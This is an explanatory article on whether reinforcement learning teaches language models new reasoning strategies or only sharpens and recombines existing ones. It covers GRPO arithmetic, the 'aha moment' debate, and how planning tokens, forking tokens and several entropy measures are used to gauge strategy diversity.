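# New strategies or recombined skills: what reinforcement learning adds to language-model reasoning, and how strategy diversity is measured

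## What reinforcement learning does to a language model, and what would count as a new strategy

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it samples the next token from those probabilities. The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a very large body of existing text that includes many worked solutions to mathematical problems.

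Developers then adjust the pretrained model in further stages. One of these, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. Models trained this way solve more problems and usually write more before answering. Researchers disagree about what the training adds. It may give a model new strategies, teach it to combine procedures it could already carry out, or only make it more likely to produce outputs it could already produce.

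In this debate, the base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. In some experiments it has only been pretrained, and in others it has also been trained to imitate example solutions. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working toward its answer.

### One round of training

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes writing an answer as a series of choices. At each step, the model chooses the next token based on the problem and everything written so far. A reward then measures how well the choices turned out. Often that reward reflects human preferences, usually as predicted by a second model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer against the known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and the reward depends on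 the result. Steps before the end of the answer receive no reward of their own.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a common way of turning such rewards into a change in the model. Take one problem and let the model answer it eight times. Say three answers are correct and earn 1, while five are wrong and earn 0. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each answer receives an "advantage", its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

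- correct answers: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29
- wrong answers: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

Every token is assigned the advantage of its answer. The update makes the tokens of the three correct answers more probable in their contexts and those of the five wrong answers less probable, with a limit on the size of each update. The updated model then samples new answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 16 answers per question and 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps.

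This arithmetic limits what the training can find. The step that made an answer correct and a pointless detour in the same answer both get +1.29. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, therefore consider improvement impossible when a model cannot sample a single correct answer.

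GRPO's original formula also averages over the tokens of each answer, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a wrong answer of 100 tokens. When Liu and colleagues removed this averaging, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers became much shorter, with little or no loss of accuracy. Longer reasoning after GRPO is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of better reasoning.

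Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is a simpler method that researchers often use as a comparison. It keeps the three correct answers from the same eight and trains the model to imitate them. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which several sampled solutions reach the answer 10, some in two calculation steps and some in one, and all of them become training examples. Some versions of RFT sample only from the starting model, while others keep sampling from the model as it changes. *DeepSeekMath* reports that continued sampling works clearly better late in training. Neither version penalizes wrong answers, as GRPO does with the −0.77. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) points out that RFT copies a bad step in a correct solution, whereas GRPO can make that step less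 likely if it appears more often in wrong answers than in correct ones.

Researchers in this field usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1% on that problem, but it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024 samples. Much of the dispute is about this difference between pass@1 and pass@k at large k.

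### The "aha moment"

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The company rewarded only correct answers and the required format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) records that pass@1 on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the January version of DeepSeek's report; a later revision gives the final score as 77.9%. The model's traces also grew longer and began to include checks and fresh starts.

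In the best-known example, an intermediate version of the model was asked to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and later wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Then it went back to the original equation. DeepSeek-AI took this as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops advanced problem-solving strategies without being taught them.

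The company's other evidence was a count of ten "reflective" words, which rose five- to sevenfold during training. The list includes "but" and "however" as well as "wait" and "verify", and a raw count goes up whenever answers get longer. On a set of mathematics questions, Liu and colleagues found that correct answers averaged 621 characters from DeepSeek-V3-Base and 4,965 from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. That growth could account for the extra words even if the model used them no more often per character, though it would not explain why "wait", nearly absent early in training, surged only after step 8,000.

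By March 2025 two groups had looked at what base models do before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 questions from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and found that some of its answers already contained self-reflection, such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." To limit false positives, they counted an answer only when both a keyword search and a second language model detected reflection. Reflection was more common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers than in its base model's. But when they sampled 100 R1-Zero answers to each of a set of questions and compared those with and without reflection, the reflective answers were no more accurate in nearly half of the comparisons.

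In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B ended at about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B at about 30%. Before training, Qwen's traces already contained far more checking, backtracking, setting of subgoals and working backwards from the target. The researchers therefore tried training Llama on examples of these behaviours first, and reinforcement learning then brought it level with Qwen. This worked even when the solutions in the examples were wrong, but examples padded to the same length with meaningless filler gave no such benefit. They argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that appears in successful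 answers.

These findings show that reflection did not first appear during reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning taught the model something. A base model that sometimes writes "let's try again" may not be able to retry usefully, and Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that showing old behaviours in use does not prove the absence of new skills.

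### Three claims that are easy to confuse

DeepSeek's own example can help distinguish the competing claims. Squaring twice gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0, which looks hard to solve for x but is only quadratic in a. Treating a as the unknown and x as known, the quadratic formula gives a perfect square under the root, (2x + 1)², so a = x² + x + 1 or a = x² − x. Only a = x² + x + 1 is compatible with the original equation when a > 1, and it leaves a single solution, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, which is also the required sum. If anything here counts as a strategy, it is swapping the roles of a and x.

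**Sharpening.** Suppose the base model writes this complete solution in one sample out of 200 and otherwise gets stuck on the fourth-degree equation. After reinforcement learning, it writes the solution most of the time. The training has made an existing solution more likely without changing it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) calls this possibility "distribution sharpening" and offers evidence for it. Sampling from base models in a different way, without further training, nearly matched the single-answer accuracy of reinforcement learning on the kinds of task used in training.

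**Recombination.** Suppose the base model can expand squares, apply the quadratic formula when the coefficients are letters, and rearrange a formula to solve for any letter. It does each reliably when a problem requires only that skill. It almost never combines them to solve problems with nested roots, but after reinforcement learning it does. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar test. A model practises finding common divisors of whole numbers and, separately, roots of polynomials, and is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

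**Invention.** Suppose the base model never treats a parameter as the unknown, in this problem or any easier one, however we word the request, but does so after reinforcement learning. Then the base model lacked one of the component skills as well as their combination.

Reinforcement learning has precedents for invention outside language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) points to algorithms that quickly learn complex behaviour without any pretraining. For a language model, the GRPO arithmetic is an obstacle, because an answer has to succeed at least once before training can favour it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a way around this, using graded rewards first and all-or-nothing rewards later. The model then went abruptly from failing to mastering families of problems that the base model never solved within the sampling budget. This is good evidence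 that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpening, but it is not yet evidence of invention, because a model can have all the skills it needs and still fail every problem in a family.

Two tests would distinguish the claims. In the first, researchers would sample the base model many times on the whole problem and read the correct answers, since a lucky guess also passes the checker. If any of them exchange a and x, sharpening is a sufficient explanation. If none do, researchers would give the base model separate problems that each require one part of the solution. Success on all of them suggests recombination, while repeated failure on any part suggests invention.

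Both tests are hard to run. A language model gives nearly every continuation some probability, so "never" means "not in the number of samples drawn". Abdulsalam and colleagues add that, with an ordinary pretrained model, it is usually unclear whether a behaviour was absent, improbable, or already in the pretraining data. The wording of the prompt can also change the result substantially. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when they gave it the bare question and 0.0% when they wrapped the question in DeepSeek's template. Anyone who tested only with that template would have credited reinforcement learning with skills the model already had.

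Whether a strategy counts as new also depends on how finely we divide skills into parts. Treating *a* as the unknown could be a single part, or it could be a combination of rearranging formulas and ignoring the custom of solving for *x*. If the parts are as small as individual tokens, everything a model writes is a recombination. We can therefore test a claim of invention only against a list of parts drawn up beforehand, which is one reason why some of the most informative experiments use artificial tasks.

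### "New" and "recombined" are not opposites

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (September 2025), Wang, Xu and colleagues stress new strategic exploration, but the strategies they describe are both new and recombined, two categories that much of the argument treats as alternatives. In their view, a model first becomes reliable at calculation and other routine steps. Its later gains come from strategic planning, which they describe as "new ways to combine these established skills". They also hold that reinforcement learning rediscovers a strategic layer from pretraining, so the strategies are partly inherited as well.

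Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a novel strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing capabilities. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, instead count a better ability to chain reasoning steps as an improvement to an existing strategy, and conclude from their experiments that reinforcement learning does not produce entirely new behaviour. If a model learned to chain familiar steps on problems it could not solve before, the same result could therefore be a new skill under the first definition and an improved old strategy under the second. Neither definition settles the factual question of whether the base model could in practice already write the whole solution.

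AI systems proved long-open theorems in 2026, so they can produce arguments that nobody had written down before. These proofs do not show which part of training supplied the strategies, because a finished system combines the effects of pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning. Only a comparison with the system's own base model could separate those effects.

### Entropy, with a coin

Wang and colleagues rely on something cheaper than the two tests: they measure how varied a model's planning language is. Their yardstick is Shannon entropy, which expresses the uncertainty of a set of outcomes as a single number. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

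H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, since its result is more predictable, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. Four equally likely outcomes give 2 bits.

The outcomes can be anything countable. Applying the formula to a model's next-token probabilities gives token entropy. Wang and colleagues also apply it to how often a model uses each "strategic gram", a planning phrase from an automatically built list. They interpret a rise in this entropy as a sign that the model is using a wider range of strategies.

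A rise in the entropy of a model's planning phrases is not enough to show that the model has learned new strategies. Suppose a base model uses only two planning phrases, "let's check this" 90% of the time and "let's try a different approach" 10% of the time. If reinforcement learning makes them equally likely, the entropy more than doubles, from 0.47 bits to 1, but the model has gained no new phrase. Sharpening alone could cause this rise, by favouring a kind of solution that the base model already wrote occasionally.

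## How planning tokens are told apart from execution tokens

Any measure of how varied a model's planning language is depends on which words count as planning. Wang and colleagues distinguish planning from execution by function. "Let's try a different approach" directs a solution, whereas "so we add 5 to both sides" carries it out. Words can't be sorted with a dictionary, because the same word can serve either function depending on context. Labelling by hand would be subjective, and the researchers did not want to rely on a proprietary model's judgement, so they built a list of planning phrases, called strategic grams, from statistics on correct solutions.

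### Building the list

The list rests on the idea that planning phrases are reusable. "Triangle ABC" may occur thirty times in one solution and never in the next, but "let's consider the case" fits thousands of problems. Wang and colleagues expect a planning phrase to appear in many different solutions and only sparingly within each. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Extract every run of three to five consecutive words from a large collection of correct solutions. The technical name for such a run is an n-gram.
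2. Convert each phrase into a list of numbers with a sentence transformer, a model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, and let a clustering algorithm group the phrases that lie close together. "Let's try another way" and "let's try a different approach" should land in the same cluster.
3. For each cluster, count the solutions that contain at least one of its phrases. A cluster whose phrases occur in 6,000 of 10,000 solutions scores 60%, whether each of those solutions uses them once or forty times.
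4. Keep the top 20% of clusters by this score. All their phrases go on the list.

Any token inside a listed phrase then counts as a planning token, and every other token counts as an execution token, including formatting and prose that neither plans nor calculates.

The published list has about 250 entries, many of which fit Wang and colleagues' three kinds of move: deduction ("it logically follows that"), branching ("let's explore a different possibility") and backtracking ("my previous step was flawed").

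### A trace labelled by hand

Suppose a model has to find the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 and remainder 3 when divided by 7. In this invented trace, bold type marks the phrases on the published list:

> I **need to find** the smallest n. Write n as 7k + 3. **Now** 7k + 3 must leave 2 when divided by 5, **so** 2k + 3 must as well. With k = 0 that is 3, with k = 1 it is 5, and with k = 2 it is 7, which leaves 2. **So** n = 17. **Wait**, **let me verify**: 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and 17 = 2 × 7 + 3.

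Ten words get the planning label. "Need to find" states the goal and "wait, let me verify" introduces a check, so both plausibly direct the work. "Now" and the two uses of "so" only connect lines of algebra. Writing n as 7k + 3 and searching over k makes the problem easy, but this choice gets no planning label because no stock phrase introduces it. The exchange of *a* and *x* in DeepSeek's square-root problem would also go unlabeled unless the model introduced it with such a phrase.

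### What is on the list

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the list misses some planning phrases, but they claim it has high precision, meaning that the phrases it contains should really be planning. That claim is hard to accept given the entries on the list.

Nearly twenty entries are single words, including "so", "but", "since", "now", "thus", "maybe" and "okay". A search for phrases of three to five words cannot return these or six-word entries such as "break it down into manageable steps", so the published procedure cannot fully explain the list. Some entries also look like execution rather than planning. "So" is the first word of "so we add 5 to both sides", which the researchers give as an example of execution. "Rearrange the equation" and "can be rewritten as" sound like algebra, and "## step" is a heading, although the researchers count formatting as execution.

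Ordinary connectives get labelled as planning tokens because the procedure scores clusters by how common a phrase is across solutions and never checks that the phrase is rare within each one, though the original idea called for both. Connectives make up less than a tenth of the entries but probably a much larger share of the labelled tokens, since "so" and "but" are far more common in running text than "my previous step was flawed".

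To test robustness, Wang and colleagues deleted 30% of the list at random and repeated their analysis for two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The curve for the entropy of the planning phrases kept its shape for both. Their explanation is that the entropy of a frequency distribution reacts little to small changes in the frequencies, provided there are enough categories. For example, with 250 equally common phrases the entropy is log₂ 250, about 8.0 bits, and with 175 it is about 7.5 bits. If deleting phrases lowers the entropy by a similar amount at every point in training, the curve shifts down but keeps its shape.

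Random deletion also leaves the mix of entries about the same. If a third of the list were mere connectives, about a third of the shortened list would be too. The test does show that the results do not depend on the list being complete. Testing whether they depend on the entries being *planning* phrases would require deleting only the connectives, or replacing the whole list with equally common phrases that have no planning function.

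### Forking tokens

Another way to find the important tokens is to look for where a model is uncertain what to write, regardless of what the tokens mean. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the strategic grams, had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens on AIME problems and computed the token entropy at each position. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model was practically certain what to write. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is roughly the uncertainty of a fair coin flip (0.693) if the logarithm is natural, as is usual in this field.

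The researchers call the tokens in this top fifth "forking tokens". The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas.

To test whether forking tokens matter, the team varied the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random when high and more predictable when low. Lowering it only at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at other tokens. Raising it moderately at forking tokens improved accuracy, while raising it at other tokens could produce nonsense.

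They then trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. One version updated the model on every token, as usual, and the other only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, forking tokens only | Length, all tokens | Length, forking tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
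| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training on only the forking tokens, about a fifth of the total, did not reduce performance, and it improved the larger models. Training the 8B model on only the other four fifths gave much worse results. The researchers also tried Llama-3.1-8B, which first needed training on worked solutions from a stronger model. Training on only the forking tokens beat training on all tokens there too, but both versions scored so low that the researchers find this result less convincing.

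*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* concludes that reinforcement learning works mainly by improving the choices that set the direction of the reasoning. Part of the result, however, follows from the size of each token's update, whatever the token means. When a model samples a token to which it gave probability p, the update changes that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but 0.001 at p = 0.999. Deng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *I²B-LPO*, also observe that high-entropy tokens tend to produce larger updates. Dropping the near-certain tokens therefore removes little of the training signal, and training only on them leaves little to learn from. This does not explain why the 32B model gained four points. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* suggests that dropping these tokens encourages exploration, since the model's overall entropy stayed higher during training.

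They took text written by the trained 14B model and marked the most uncertain fifth of its positions, once according to the trained model and once according to its base model. The two sets shared 86.7% of their positions, so reinforcement learning mostly left the uncertain positions unchanged. That fits sharpening more naturally than it fits a new way of reasoning, although the trained model can still make different choices at the same positions.

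### How far the two definitions agree

Wang and colleagues compared their planning tokens with high-entropy tokens, which they defined as the top 30% by entropy. Most planning tokens were in this group, but they made up less than 10% of it. The researchers conclude that high entropy often reflects a choice of wording or a variation in a calculation, with no effect on the direction of the solution.

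Part of this asymmetry arises because planning tokens are rare. If they make up 2% of a text, they can fill at most 2/30, or just under 7%, of the top 30% of tokens by entropy. Comparing the overlap with chance is more informative. About 30% of randomly chosen tokens would fall in the top 30%, but more than half of planning tokens do. Planning tokens therefore have higher entropy than average, but part of the overlap may come from connectives such as "however", "thus" and "since", which have high entropy and are also on the list of strategic grams.

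Still, other work supports the conclusion that uncertainty is often about wording. Deng and colleagues note that high-entropy positions frequently involve a choice between synonyms. They sort high-entropy tokens into connectors ("therefore", "however"), words a model uses to monitor its own work ("let's check", "wait") and words that merely keep the text fluent or on topic ("the", "problem", "correct"). Under this scheme, the strategic grams would include both connectors and monitoring words, and only the monitoring words come close to what most people would call planning.

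### Word lists, outcomes and judges

The simplest classifier matches words against a fixed vocabulary. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, count 43 words and phrases as planning, including "first", "so", "but", "if", "verify" and "wait". Numbers, operators, brackets and single-letter variables count as execution, and the classifier ignores everything else. In the invented trace, the planning tokens would be "so" (twice), "wait", "let" and "verify", while "need to find" would be ignored.

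Shen and colleagues' vocabulary also includes "calculate" and "solve", so they count a word that announces a calculation as planning, while Wang and colleagues treat calculation as the standard case of execution. Shen and colleagues describe their method as a coarse proxy that misses planning without explicit markers. They find that planning words make up 1.89% of all tokens but 15.75% of the most uncertain 1%. This shows a strong link between uncertainty and the words on their list, but not necessarily between uncertainty and planning.

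Zhao, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, object that neither high entropy nor a place on a list says whether a phrase helps. In their data, correct and wrong answers to the same questions had nearly the same distribution of entropy, and many high-entropy words were about equally common in both. They let the outcomes decide instead. For each problem they sample six answers and compare how often each phrase of two to five tokens occurs in the correct and the wrong ones. The score of a phrase g is

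S(g) = log [(P(g | correct) + δ) / (P(g | wrong) + δ)]

Here δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and a cap keeps rare phrases from receiving extreme scores. Ignoring δ, a phrase scores log 2, or about 0.69, if it is twice as frequent in correct answers as in wrong ones, 0 if it is equally frequent in both, and about −0.69 if it is twice as frequent in wrong answers. The score counts only if the phrase's tokens have an average entropy of at least 2.5, a filter meant to exclude routine steps. Training then adds the score to the advantage of those tokens, which favours some phrases and discourages others within the same answer.

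STRIDE was compared with earlier methods on three base models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.6% with GRPO, 42.2% with training on forking tokens, 42.0% with a method by Wang and colleagues that gives planning tokens extra credit, and 44.7% with STRIDE. On all three models, the forking-token method and Wang and colleagues' method scored within 0.7 points of each other, even though they select largely different tokens. A gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a method has correctly identified the planning tokens.

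*STRIDE* has the advantage of taking its labels from results, but those labels are only correlations. For example, a model may write "therefore" more often when a solution is already going well. Six answers are also few for estimating a frequency. The researchers acknowledge that a high score does not prove that a phrase helped. The entropy filter may also remove real planning phrases, because the last words of "let's try a different approach" are nearly certain given the first ones. The researchers do have evidence that phrases are a better unit than single tokens. When they scored single tokens, the average fell from 44.7% to 40.4% according to their table, or 41.6% according to their text.

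Researchers can ask a second language model to read a whole passage and judge what it does, instead of matching phrases. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses such a judge to identify reflection. Under the judge's instructions, a passage counts as reflection only if it includes an action, such as testing a result on a concrete case or correcting a step. A sentence that only expresses doubt or confidence doesn't count, whatever words it contains. This method is much closer to the functional definition that Wang and colleagues started with.

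Wang and colleagues also used a judge, asking GPT-4o for the main reason each wrong solution failed and sorting the replies into planning errors and all others. Planning errors fell more than other errors during training in every model, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Base the other errors did not fall at all. This supports their account without relying on the phrase list. However, the result depends on what the judge counts as a planning error, and its instructions included conceptual misunderstandings. Judges can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Kou, Hou and colleagues found in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) that automated judges of how often models revise their work could report the opposite trend from human labellers.

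### Whether a phrase marks the act it names

All the methods based on wording assume that a model that writes "wait" is reconsidering something, and that a model that never writes it is not. Kou and colleagues tested this on openly released models by tracking the word through 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that almost never used it. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of the runs, "wait" still occurred less than once per 20,000 tokens, and other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it. In the most extreme case, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B rose from 10.8% to 91.4% and used the word four times in 2.4 million tokens, although the prompt format had made its starting score unusually low.

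Models usually pick up the word from training data. In the OLMo-3 7B model, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 occurrences per thousand tokens during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining for which the developers had added reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning can then raise the frequency further, and in one OLMo-3 run it rose from about 5 to nearly 13 per thousand. The frequency of a planning phrase thus depends partly on which texts a model was trained on, so two models that plan equally well could score very differently on any list of phrases.

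Words like "wait" do carry some information, however. Kou and colleagues gave models the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait", "hmm", "actually" or a similar word followed within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 was better at distinguishing incorrect beginnings from correct ones, but it also used these words more often overall, including after correct beginnings.

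One word can also serve different purposes within a single trace, but a list of strategic grams gives it the same label each time. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability a model gives to its answer as the trace proceeds, and finds that many uses of "wait" appear near a sudden jump in that probability. Before the jump, "wait" tends to extend or reconsider the reasoning, as in "Wait, but in this case". After it, phrases such as "Wait, but let me double-check" introduce a restatement or a check. The "wait" in the invented trace is of this later kind, since it comes after the trace has stated n = 17.

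The checks a model makes after reaching an answer seldom change it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every possible answer in each trace, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample. They counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

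These traces were still useful as training material. Kang and colleagues cut correct traces off after the first through sixth appearance of an answer, and trained two models on equal amounts of text from each cutoff. Models trained on the longest traces were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Almost all of that gain came from getting the first answer right, and only 0.3 points came from later correction. The researchers suggest that the extra text exposes a model to more ways of solving the same problem. Phrases that don't help with the answer at hand can therefore still accompany better reasoning, so correlating phrase counts with accuracy can be misleading.

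The apparent relationship between reflection and difficulty also depends on how reflection is defined. Kang and colleagues find more reflection on easy problems than on hard ones. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that reflection increases with difficulty, but it counts thirteen keywords anywhere in the trace, including "but", "however" and "check". Hard problems lead to long reasoning before the first answer, and that reasoning contains many of these words. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses only two English keywords, "wait" and "but".

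The most direct evidence on empty steps comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*. They stop a model after a given step, make it answer at once and record the probability of its original final answer. Then they slightly change the numbers in that step and measure again. They run this comparison once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step is needed, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps also altered, to test whether the step is enough by itself to support the answer. The step's score is the average size of the two changes in probability. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first comparison and from 0.30 to 0.20 in the second, the score is (0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.06.

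The researchers call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On the MATH problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. Removing the lower-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps largely preserved its accuracy. Some decorative steps were checks. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier reasoning but left a correct verification in place, and the model gave the wrong answer despite the verification.

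Most decorative steps, however, were intermediate calculations, so the problem is not limited to reflective language. The test also suits calculations better than planning phrases. It changes numbers, and "let's try a different approach" contains none. It also elicits an answer immediately after the step, whereas such a phrase would affect the answer through the text that follows. A low score can therefore show that a verification had no influence on the answer, but it is weak evidence about whether a change of direction did. Testing that would require removing the phrase and letting the model continue without it.

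## N-gram entropy and conditional entropy as measures of diversity

Besides token entropy and the entropy of strategic grams, researchers can compute the entropy of the words that follow a planning phrase. During a single training run, one of these three measures can rise while another falls.

### Three formulas

**Average token entropy** measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. Let π(v) be the probability of token v, given the problem and everything written so far. The entropy at position t, as Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) define it in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, is

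Hₜ = −Σᵥ π(v) log π(v)

The average entropy of a trace is the sum of Hₜ over its tokens divided by the number of tokens. If a trace has ten tokens, and two of them are each chosen from two equally likely options, each of those two choices has an entropy of 1 bit. If the other eight tokens are certain, the average is 0.2 bits per token.

**Strategic-gram entropy, H(S),** needs only the finished text. If planning phrase s occurs nₛ times among N planning phrases in all, its share is p(s) = nₛ/N, and

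H(S) = −Σₛ p(s) log₂ p(s)

If a model uses four planning phrases, one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each, its entropy is H(S) = 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂ 10 ≈ 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 bits. If it used each phrase 25% of the time, the entropy would be 2 bits.

Entropy in bits is easier to interpret when converted to an effective number of phrases, 2 raised to the power H(S). The equal shares give 4, the actual number of phrases. The unequal shares give about 2.6, so the model's planning language is as varied as if it used 2.6 phrases equally often. Each additional bit of entropy doubles the effective number.

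**Conditional entropy, H(P|S),** describes what comes after a planning phrase. P is the procedural phrase that follows, such as "substitute x = 3". For each strategic gram, we compute the entropy of its continuations, and then average these entropies, weighted by how common each gram is:

H(P|S) = Σₛ p(s) H(P | S = s)

Here is an invented model with two strategic grams.

| Strategic gram | Share | What follows | Entropy of what follows |
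|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 75% | substitutes the answer back (90%) or repeats the calculation (10%) | 0.47 bits |
| "another approach" | 25% | factors, squares both sides, changes variables or lists small cases (25% each) | 2 bits |

The conditional entropy is 0.75 × 0.47 + 0.25 × 2 ≈ 0.85 bits. H(S) for the same model is 0.81 bits, and adding the two gives the entropy of the pairs of planning phrase and continuation, 1.66 bits. H(S) can therefore rise while the entropy of the pairs stays the same, if the model uses more kinds of plan but carries each one out in fewer ways.

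The table simplifies by describing actions instead of quoting words. In real traces, nearly every calculation contains its own numbers and variable names, so almost every continuation would be unique. A value of H(P|S) therefore means little unless we know how many words were included and whether "substitute x = 3" and "substitute y = 5" were counted as the same phrase.

### How token entropy can fall while H(S) rises

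On their project page, Wang and colleagues attribute the opposite movements to the large number of execution tokens. As a model becomes reliable at arithmetic and formatting, those tokens become more predictable and lower the average entropy, even if the model's planning becomes more varied.

For example, a trace of 100 tokens might contain 5 planning tokens with an average entropy of 1 bit and 95 execution tokens with an average of 0.4 bits, which gives an overall average of 0.43 bits. If training raises the planning average to 1.5 bits and lowers the execution average to 0.1 bits, the overall average falls to 0.17 bits, even though the model is less certain about its planning than before. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that a falling token entropy does not prove that a model has stopped trying different plans.

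H(S) can also rise when token entropy falls everywhere, including at planning tokens. For example, a model might always write "let me verify" after reaching an answer and "consider the case where" when a problem mentions odd and even numbers. Its token entropy at both points is zero, but if the two situations are equally common, H(S) is 1 bit. Token entropy measures uncertainty in a given context, while H(S) pools all contexts. A high H(S) may therefore come from a model that varies its plan within the same situation, or from one that has a fixed plan for each situation.

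### Two measures called "semantic entropy"

Wang and colleagues call H(S) "semantic entropy", but Kuhn and colleagues had already used that name for a different measure in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the earlier measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to find questions on which a model makes up arbitrary answers.

To compute semantic entropy, researchers sample about ten answers to one question and group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" form a single group. If P(c) is the probability of an answer in group c, the semantic entropy is −Σ P(c) log P(c). When the model's probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each group is used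 as P(c).

In this earlier sense, high semantic entropy suggests that an answer may be wrong. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy computed without grouping by meaning, and guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues instead treat high strategic-gram entropy as a good sign.

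The earlier measure is also used in research on RLVR, which makes the shared name more confusing. Cao and colleagues group a model's solutions to each mathematics problem by final answer and compute the entropy of the groups. They treat high entropy as a sign of a difficult problem, and train on problems in order from low to high entropy. They also describe high semantic entropy as evidence of diverse reasoning paths, but grouping by final answer cannot show this, because two different methods that reach the same answer fall into the same group.

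Cao and colleagues' semantic entropy and H(S) can differ on the remainder problem from the invented trace, whose answer is 17. If ten solutions use ten different methods and all reach 17, the semantic entropy is zero, regardless of H(S). If ten solutions use the same three stock phrases and reach ten different answers, the semantic entropy is 3.3 bits when each answer counts equally, while H(S) is at most 1.6 bits.

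### Differences between problems

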